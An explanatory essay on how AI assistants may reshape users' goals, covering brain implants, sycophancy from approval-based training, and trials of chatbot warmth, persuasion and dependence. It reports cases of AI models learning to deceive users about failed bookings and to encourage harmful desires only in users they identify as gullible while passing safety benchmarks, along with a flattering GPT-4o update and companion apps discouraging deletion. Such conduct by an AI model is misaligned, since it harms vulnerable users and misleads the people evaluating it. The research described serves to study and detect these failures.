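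The German company CorTec has partly combined reading and stimulation in one implant. The device stimulated the brain of a man recovering from a stroke to help him move again, and he also used it to control a computer by thought. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the company's claim that this is the first documented case of one implant doing both. The stimulation was a treatment for movement, but the case suggests that one device could eventually carry a person's commands to a computer and the computer's signals back.

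More ambitious designs are mostly still proposals. In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on an interface made of living neurons, which laboratories would grow and surgeons would lay on the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain, where a camera or electrodes could read them and light could stimulate them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). A patent doesn't show that the method works.

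Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's head Sam Altman, wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. It raised $252 million in its first large funding round, with OpenAI among the investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. The company aims to exchange information with neurons and hopes to reach billions of them, according to Inc. Russia. It wants to restore lost functions but also to extend what healthy people can perceive and create, so its plans are closer to Musk's AI layer than any current implant is. A product could take years or decades.

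### What an implant cannot do, and what may come next

No implant is known to install a specific goal, such as a wish to leave a choir or support a political party. Stimulation can alter broad states like anxiety, energy and drive. It has sometimes produced a definite new want, as it apparently did when Mr. B. began wanting to listen to Johnny Cash, but nobody had intended that result or would know how to produce a preference for a different musician. Each electrode affects many nerve cells at once, and researchers have not found a pattern of activity that corresponds to a particular ambition, let alone a way to create one.

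A cruder method might also work. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge describe, rats came to want whatever was present while researchers activated cells in the amygdala. An implant that gave a burst of drive each time a person opened a certain app might strengthen the urge to open it, even if nobody understood how the brain represents the app. Heath attempted something similar in 1972, but one uncontrolled case isn't enough evidence that he changed a lasting desire. The electrodes in today's patients are also less precise than the light used to activate selected cells in the rats.

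Reading brain states also has limits. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system that reconstructed the gist of language from brain scans, but only after long training on each participant. It failed when participants didn't cooperate, and they could disrupt it by thinking about something else. Better sensors and software may weaken this protection, according to the essay.

Researchers expect devices in the next few years to track brain activity over minutes, which would suit mood better than the two-second window in Scangos's device. Synchron's chief executive wants an implant that can reach several brain regions at once. Neuralink plans to begin implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, although the company has often been too optimistic about its hardware.

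An AI layer might not need to stimulate the brain. UNIAN also reports that Altman would not want an implant in his own head, but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it. A device would only have to read the question, since the answer could arrive through an earphone. The Neuralink participant who is connected for 17 hours a day already has the part of such a system that reads the brain. If he used it to talk to a chatbot, any influence the chatbot had on him would come from how its developers had trained it to answer.

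## 2024 to 2026: assistants trained on approval, and trials of what they do to users

If people's approval counts toward a chatbot's score in training, the chatbot can learn to please them without being instructed to.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains a common signal called a preference model, a second program that has learned from people's choices to predict which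 of two answers they would prefer.

This kind of training can greatly amplify small preferences. Suppose Ruth asks whether she was right to hang up on her friend, and 55 of 100 raters prefer the answer that takes her side. A model that imitated the raters would take her side 55 per cent of the time, but one trained to get the highest score would, with enough training, do it nearly every time, because that answer always scores a little better. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to agree and flatter at the expense of accuracy.

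Who does the rating also matters. Paid raters mostly judge answers that don't concern them, and the model has no information about them. Users judge advice about their own lives, usually before they know how it turned out, and the model can fit its answer to what they have just said. Companies still have good reasons to train on users' ratings, because they cost nothing and show what customers like.

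### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from ratings like these. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, in four settings. After each round, they trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

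| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as going back to drugs | Encourage the desire and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip | Replies that did not mention a failed booking | Claim that the booking had worked, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Omit the risks, so that more users tried it |
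| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had behaved well in most of these situations before training, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Models from a different family, Gemma-2, did the same, including one over three times the size of the first model.

Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers next made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model could tell the two groups apart by a short description of each user, which hinted either that the person was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires and give everyone else proper advice. The effect also appeared with descriptions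 that did not hint at gullibility.

Such a small group is enough because a model can learn to treat it differently from other users. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart can get all 100 by encouraging only the two who want it. Manipulating those two gains only two approvals but loses none, so training does not discourage it.

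Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. Using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The model stopped lying about bookings but avoided bad ratings in a subtler way, by asking users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

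On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original, and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users was indistinguishable from it. A test that averages over ordinary questions will rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding the safety examples improved the benchmark scores of models that were still harmful, which made the benchmarks more misleading.

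The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about anything like intent. But it suggests that a company could read the reasoning and find only stated concern for its customers.

The researchers simulated all of these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are. In the therapy setting, the model also exploited desires that users already had, rather than spending months making an independent person dependent, which would be closer to Ruth's case. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably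 worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real product changed in a similar way when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

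The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It hasn't shown how much each change contributed, so the episode is consistent with the experiments with simulated users but doesn't confirm their findings.

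OpenAI did test the update, and its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do, whereas this update put the users themselves at risk. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the approval process. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other people's. These users liked the model, but the update had partly trained it to win thumbs-up ratings, so a test based on such ratings was likely to favour it whether or not it was good for people.

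Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because its measurements were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, to test for sycophancy before launch, and to try some updates with volunteers first.

The response was quick because the flattery was obvious. In its first statement, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Nobody has measured how many of them are as easy to win over as the simulated minority, but if one in fifty were, a model that flattered only those people would affect ten million users, and few of the others would see anything to complain about.

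No one measured how those few days affected ChatGPT's users, either. To find out whether an agreeable assistant changes people, researchers have to randomly assign people to different assistants and track them over time.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an early trial of this kind. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. The groups differed in how people used ChatGPT (by typing, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice that responded more expressively) and in what they were assigned to talk about (anything, personal matters such as what they were grateful for, or impersonal ones such as the history of technology).

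The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life). Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes.

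The differences between groups were also small. At equal levels of use, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent. These comparisons are slightly weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide, because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the voice itself affected. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed, so people in different groups who used it for the same amount of time may have had different reasons for doing so.

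The result most relevant to an AI layer is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less socialising. This held in all the groups, even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonely and then talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their starting score would not account for this. The correlation is a good reason to study heavy users, but it doesn't show that they would have been less lonely if they had used the chatbot less.

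Heavy use was also rare in the trial. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was under 28. Ruth's hour on a bad evening would have been far outside that range.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

To find out whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment, researchers need to vary that behaviour and keep everything else the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. Hannah Rose Kirk, the first author, had also led the paper that proposed the term "social reward hacking".

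Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which determine what the model writes next. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to those in one layer to push the model toward a particular kind of behaviour. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was written as if seeking a relationship with the user, for example with jokes, expressions of emotion or personal confidences, and the other was formal and detached. Adding the vector made the model, Llama-3.1-70B, warmer, subtracting it made the model colder, and adding half of it gave half the dose.

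The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated tests, requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends" shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions of a chatbot, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional topics or British politics, and to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or one that didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

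At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as the warm versions became less engaging and the cold ones more so. Companies that train a model on reactions to a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will value its warmth a month later.

As a measure of attachment, participants rated each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People with warm versions averaged 6 points more sadness than people with cold ones, and this gap widened over the month instead of fading. They also felt about 10 points better understood, but that feeling declined. At the end, they rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers. A single session had no detectable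 effect on that likelihood a month later.

People responded most strongly to moderately warm versions, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was at a little over half the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit from warmth. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect also weakened over the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction. There was no clear difference in loneliness or social connection either.

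Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of doses, its sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with people, and the trial can't separate this from the effect of its jokes and confidences.

### Changed wants or changed habits

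Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using the distinction between liking and wanting from research on reward and addiction. Participants seemed to like the warm chatbot less over time and want it more. Individual ratings moved in these opposite directions for 23 per cent of people. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. For warm versions combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11.

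The trial measured wanting by people's sadness about the conversations ending, which is a feeling about a loss and not the drive that the animal experiments measured. Average sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Sorting people by the direction of their ratings also puts someone whose sadness rose by one point and whose enjoyment fell by one point in the same group as someone with a serious problem. Ordinary fluctuation would put some people in that group, which makes 23 per cent a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent, but it doesn't explain why more of them had used the warm versions.

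The trial could not directly observe whether people used the chatbot out of habit, regardless of whether they wanted to. The researchers paid them to talk to it every weekday, so nobody could gradually start using it more. Their only free choice came at the end, when they could spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four per cent did so, and people were about twice as likely to after a month as after one session. But the one-session participants were a separate group that the researchers had not assigned at random, and the warm versions of the chatbot did not produce more goodbyes on average than the cold ones.

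The best evidence that people's wants changed is the rise in their intention to seek AI companionship. People could state this intention, the researchers had measured it beforehand, and because participants were assigned at random, the chatbot's warmth probably caused the difference. The result meets Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, except that the comparison group used a colder chatbot instead of none. The shift was modest, at 6 points in 100, and the researchers did not check later whether people acted on it.

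The shift may also be partly what Elster called learning. Someone who had never tried a friendly chatbot might find it pleasant and plan to use one again. But people's enjoyment fell as their attachment grew, and their wellbeing did not measurably improve, which counts against this explanation. The trial therefore supports the claim that a warm chatbot can increase people's desire for chatbots like it. It doesn't show whether they cared less about their friends, work or hobbies.

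After a month with a warm version of the chatbot, people also gave slightly more credence to the idea that AI systems in general are conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Most still didn't believe it. A single session had no such effect.

### The case that companions help

Companions may also benefit users. Fang's group and Kirk's cite earlier studies in which chatbots made people less lonely or improved their mood, and one in which some users said a companion had helped them through suicidal thoughts. In Kirk's trial, a third of participants had already used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, and many of them presumably found it worthwhile.

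These findings may not conflict with the trial. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so if talking to either for ten minutes a day had helped people equally, the difference would still have been zero. Their sample also represented the general population, most of whom were not badly isolated. A companion might do little for them but a lot for someone who would otherwise speak to nobody all day. A study that measures loneliness right after a conversation could also reflect the brief lift in mood that Kirk's participants reported.

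Comparison with the single-session group gives a rough idea of the effect of regular use. People who discussed politics with the chatbot for a month had better emotional health at the end than people who had talked to it once. Those who discussed their emotions were no better or worse off than the single-session group. Because the two groups were not randomly assigned, other differences between them may explain the benefit. If the benefit is real, it apparently came from talking regularly about something outside oneself. For Ruth, that would favor conversations about her choir or her translation over another one about her feelings.

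The other result that should reassure people is that the largest group of participants, 45 per cent, came to like the chatbot more and feel more attached to it, which is how people ordinarily respond to something they enjoy. Only 18 per cent came to like it less and feel less attached.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

In trials, researchers tell people what to talk about and for how long. To see what people do by choice, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values.

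The second of these, which they call value judgement distortion, is closest to a change in what someone wants. They counted a conversation as having the potential for it when the user left moral judgements to the chatbot. If Ruth asked whether her friend had behaved badly and the chatbot helped her work out what she expected from a friend, the conversation would not count. It would count as moderate if she regularly asked the chatbot to decide who was right, and as severe if she relied on the chatbot for moral judgement in general.

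Two versions of Claude read the conversations, and no person did. The first discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as most programming tasks. The second, which was more capable, graded the rest and wrote anonymous summaries of groups of similar ones. When the researchers compared its grades with people's, more than 95 per cent were within one level. The scale has only four levels, so Claude and people could still disagree considerably about how serious a case is.

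Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgements, 1 in 1,300 for false beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. At the rate for value judgements, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 in which someone was handing over their moral judgement. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

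In the summaries, people asked "am I wrong" and "does he love me" dozens of times in one conversation. The chatbot called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told them to leave. Users almost always asked for these judgments and seldom argued with them. The chatbot usually didn't ask what they wanted from the relationship.

In the December sample, the researchers found no one who had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. They did find some people who had acted on false beliefs and some who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Their method would miss most changes in values, because it could recognise one only if the person expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone who had truly come to see a friend differently would have nothing to regret.

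The study also connects these conversations to training. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, so users do object once they notice. Ratings were still above average where people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Such conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether the model, the users or the reasons for leaving a rating had changed.

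The researchers wrote 360 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the person's judgement as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore didn't have the full bias of the thumbs-up ratings, and that bias doesn't mean that Anthropic's training pushes Claude toward giving verdicts. But the preference model also did nothing to correct the chatbot's existing tendency.

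### How long persuasion lasts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI systems can change people's minds when that is their task, which nobody had asked Claude to do. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, argued by text for positions on British policy. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well.

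The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Their advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message to the debaters' 54 and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from false ones. In another experiment, participants were given a £1 bonus that they could keep or give away, and the AI raised an average of about 15 pence more per participant for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

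In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect among the 2,782 who answered about policy had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

This follow-up is the longest among the experiments described so far, and it is evidence against the idea that one conversation can easily redirect a person. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the shift in moral ratings was still there after two weeks, but that may have been too soon to see it fade. An opinion about a policy is also much easier to change than an aim someone has organised their life around.

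The decay is less reassuring when someone talks to an assistant every evening. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, because a later conversation can renew a fading effect. Their participants also had no history with the AI, whereas people can spend months getting used to a companion. If Ruth lost interest in the choir even temporarily, she could lose her place in it.

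### What the trials have not measured

None of these trials asked people about their life goals at the start and then checked a year later whether they still had them. Fang's and Kirk's groups followed people for about a month and measured their feelings, their attachment to the chatbot and their beliefs about AI. Hackenburg's group waited longer but asked about policies and donations. Sharma's group saw people's real concerns, but only one conversation at a time. Researchers could find no effect on any of these measures and still miss someone like Ruth, who feels fine but has given up singing.

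To test whether assistants change people's aims, researchers would first need to record the projects and relationships that participants cared about. They would then give some participants an assistant tuned to their evening mood, some an assistant tuned to their own stated plans, and some no assistant. After a year, the researchers could ask participants what they still cared about and compare their answers with their actions, since someone may say that music matters to them long after they have stopped rehearsing. They could then take the assistants away for a few months to see which interests came back. Finally, they could explain how each assistant had been trained and ask participants whether they approved of the changes.

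Such a trial would have to be large. If 20 per cent of people would drop an important project within a year anyway, and an assistant raised this to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is feasible, since Kirk's main trial had about 800 people with warm versions and 800 with cold ones.

But an assistant might affect only a small minority of users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. If 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and all of them gave up their project, the overall rate would rise only from 20 to 21.6 per cent. Detecting that rise would take about 10,000 people in each group, unless the researchers knew in advance which users were vulnerable. The companies that run these assistants already compare versions on far more people, but the A/B test that OpenAI described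 measured ratings and usage.

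## 2023 to 2026: whose goals a person and an AI pursue together

A trial could show that an assistant caused Ruth to drop a project without showing whose purpose the change served. Someone might respond that the question makes no sense, because an assistant she relies on every day has become part of her mind, so its purposes are hers.

The best-known argument for counting a tool as part of a mind comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because the notebook does for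 him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, and he accepts it automatically when he reads it. He also consciously accepted it earlier, which is why he wrote it down, though they think this fourth condition is open to dispute. A fast connection is not on the list, which counts against Musk's emphasis on bandwidth when he argues for an AI layer.

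Ruth's assistant meets the first two conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that sensible users of a language model don't meet the third, automatic acceptance, because it is the main way that teams of people and AI go wrong. They consult the model and then judge its answer. Late on a bad evening, Ruth may accept her assistant's answer without judging it, and so meet the third condition.

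Even if she met all four conditions, we wouldn't know whose goals the assistant served. Suppose the owner of a rival museum secretly changes the address in Otto's notebook. By the first three conditions, Otto now believes the new address, so he walks to the rival's door, and his own belief serves the rival. Clark and Chalmers mention tampering as a puzzle but don't resolve it. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett argue more generally that people's ability to rely on outside aids also lets others exploit them through those aids. Their examples include electronic gambling machines. Others can exploit a person more flexibly through an AI system than through a notebook, because the system's makers can adjust it according to how the user reacts.

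### One piece of advice, five explanations

In March of her second year with the assistant, a publisher in Lisbon offers Ruth a two-year job. The novel she half translated is Portuguese, so the work suits her, but she knows nobody there and the pay is slightly lower. The company behind her assistant doesn't sell its service in Portugal. She discusses the offer with the assistant for two weeks, and it advises her to stay where she is.

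The advice could serve any of five sets of aims, or a mixture of them.

| Whose aims | Why the assistant would advise staying | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's present feelings | The move frightens her, and deciding against it brings relief tonight | The advice changes with her mood while the offer stays the same |
| Ruth's considered aims | Staying fits what she wants from the next few years when she has time to think | The advice is steady across moods, changes when a fact relevant to those aims changes, and includes points she would rather not hear |
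| The company's aims | The company would lose her subscription | The advice changes when only the company's stake changes |
| Aims the system learned in training | Caution earned good ratings in training, so the system advises it to nearly everyone | The advice persists where it serves neither the user nor the company |
| No one's | She and the assistant built on a few chance remarks until staying seemed obvious | Near-identical conversations end in opposite, equally firm advice, which neither her earlier aims nor the company's stake predicts |

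"Aim" in the fourth row means only a stable tendency to bring about some result, whether or not the system has anything like wishes.

Ruth can try the first test herself by asking her question on a calm Sunday morning and again on a bad Thursday night. The third test needs someone who can ask many times. Suppose an auditor sends the assistant 1,000 versions of her question, and in half of them the company sells its service in the destination country. If the assistant advises staying in 50 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. The auditor's imaginary users would have to resemble Ruth, because a model can learn to treat vulnerable people differently from others.

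### When following someone's intentions narrows them

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an assistant that follows a person's considered aims, as most people would probably want, may not be safe even if it understands the person's intentions perfectly and never lies. They use "agency" to mean having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the ability to achieve them.

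Mitelut and colleagues begin their argument with a system that looks for advice a person will approve of. The advice also affects what the person later wants and is able to do. Someone with a few predictable goals is easier to satisfy than someone with many, so the system will tend to favour advice that narrows the person's goals unless its objective penalises the loss of options. The person may not notice, because according to research they review, people feel in control of an action when its result matches what they expected or intended, and that feeling doesn't show where the intention came from.

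They illustrate the argument with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. In the simplest simulation, the first option always gives 1, while the others give 4, 10 or 100 with chances of 25, 10 and 1 per cent. The person chooses at random, and an AI watches and estimates what each option is worth. The AI still favoured some options, ranking the third best 31 per cent of the time and the fourth only 18 per cent, because its estimates of risky options jump after a win and then sink.

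In the next simulation, the value the person placed on each option drifted at random for 10,000 rounds, and the person kept choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable and slightly raised its value by doing so. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence, but by the end the person was choosing only one option.

Such small nudges matter because they all push in the same direction. Ten thousand random steps of one unit, up or down, mostly cancel out and typically leave a value about 100 units from where it began. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 units in one direction move it 50 units. An AI given only the person's starting values still narrowed the choices, though less. A fixed limit on how far any option's value could fall preserved the choices better, a result that Mitelut and colleagues themselves call trivial.

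These results show that narrowing can happen without deception or bad intent. They don't support the paper's stronger claim that systems that follow human intentions will necessarily converge on it. The researchers built into the simulation the assumption that recommending an option makes it more attractive. The simulated person also earned more with the AI than without it, so they were worse off only if options have value in themselves or if circumstances might change. Real people's circumstances do change. If each discussion makes staying a little more attractive, Ruth may turn down Lisbon, then stop looking at jobs elsewhere, and have few contacts left if her employer closes.

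As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring the effect of advice on a person's future goals separately. Each goal gets a value based on how good achieving it would be and how able the person is to achieve it. Simply adding these values would let a gain in one goal offset a loss in another, so the method multiplies any reduced value by a penalty weight. Suppose Ruth's career and friendships each have a value of 5, and a plan would raise her career to 9 and cut her friendships to 2. The unweighted total rises from 10 to 11. With a penalty weight of 0.25, her friendships count for only 0.5 and the total falls to 9.5, which counts against the plan.

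Somebody has to choose the weight, and a heavy one would count against the move to Lisbon and most other bold decisions, since moving abroad nearly always means giving something up. Mitelut and colleagues also concede that the effects on everyone's future goals may be impossible to compute. They suggest starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but these would rarely help someone choose between two lawful jobs.

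### When both sides keep changing

Kirk and colleagues approach the same difficulty by looking at the user's relationship with the AI. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI serve human goals while accounting for how it and its user influence each other. Alignment research usually relies on a person to set the goal and to judge whether the system has met it. A close relationship with the system can change both the goal and the judgement. Ruth may come to care less about translating, and her fondness for the assistant may lead her to judge its advice more kindly.

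Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person that such a system has to handle, all of which arise in Ruth's decision. The first is between comfort now and growth later. The assistant could deal with the visa office for her, or it could leave the calls to her so that she finds out she can manage abroad. The second concerns autonomy. The assistant could offer her evidence about the job or exploit her attachment. The third is between AI and human company. If she went to Lisbon, having the assistant with her might make it easier not to meet anyone. Kirk and colleagues connect these conflicts to psychological needs for competence, autonomy and human connection. They don't say which need should take priority when two conflict, and they acknowledge that it is still hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

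If a person and an AI keep changing each other, the result may not be anyone's goal. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for creative processes that fall between what a person intends and what an outside system contributes. They write about creative work, but a decision can also form this way.

A toy model shows how. Suppose Ruth has made one remark in favour of Lisbon and one against it. Every evening the assistant mentions one of her past remarks at random, and she adds another on the same side. Neither Ruth nor the assistant favours either outcome. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After 100 evenings, the number of remarks in favour is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 101. In about half of all runs, at least three-quarters of the remarks are on the same side. By then, another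 remark changes the share in favour by less than one percentage point.

Ruth would then have a firm opinion and months of her own sincere remarks to support it, but she might have had the opposite opinion if the first few evenings had gone differently. The model shows that a long, consistent record of what someone has said is weak evidence that they chose the goal, particularly if the assistant decided which remarks to bring up again. It doesn't establish that people actually drift like this, because real conversations contain reasons and friends interrupt them.

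Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to whole societies. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI seizes power. Their chapter on culture is the most relevant to human goals, because people learn much of what they want from the culture around them. Their example is the modern Western ideal of individual freedom, which many earlier societies would have found wrong or incomprehensible.

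In the past, ideas and customs needed people to spread them. Some harmful ones spread anyway, but customs that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems could weaken this protection by producing and spreading culture themselves. They could also test variations on people much faster than a society learns to resist the harmful ones. AI companions make this change attractive because they offer affection and patience that many people cannot easily get from others. Kulveit and colleagues say that a world full of companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but that people would be less able to steer their culture.

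*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This criticism matters a great deal for predictions of a culture run mainly by machines, but less for AI companions, because many people already use them.

Human values and technology could also change each other over generations. If advanced AI systems did whatever people wanted, but also supplied drugs, implants and media that changed those wants, they would be altering the goals they were meant to serve. People might approve of each change, as Gandhi did with his pills, and end up with values their ancestors would have rejected. Preserving today's values would prevent this but, like Gandhi's fence, it would protect bad values along with good ones.

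One reply is to keep only people's basic values fixed and let everything else change as they learn. A man who stops despising foreigners after he meets some may have corrected a factual mistake without changing what he fundamentally cares about. This works for clear cases, but few people could say which of their values are basic. Another reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee the danger and help people avoid it. It would still have to decide which generation's values to protect. Yudkowsky's proposal to serve the wishes people would have if they knew more had the same problem.

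### What the company stands to gain

A company's interests are easier to investigate than any of this, because the company has to set prices and publish policies. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* observes that people extend their minds into phones controlled by companies with their own material interests. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could design an AI adviser to steer users toward choices that benefit the company or its business partners.

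Companies that make AI companions have an interest in keeping people talking. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2023 report that users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, spent about four times as long on it as ChatGPT users did on ChatGPT. They also report that Replika's companion chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app.

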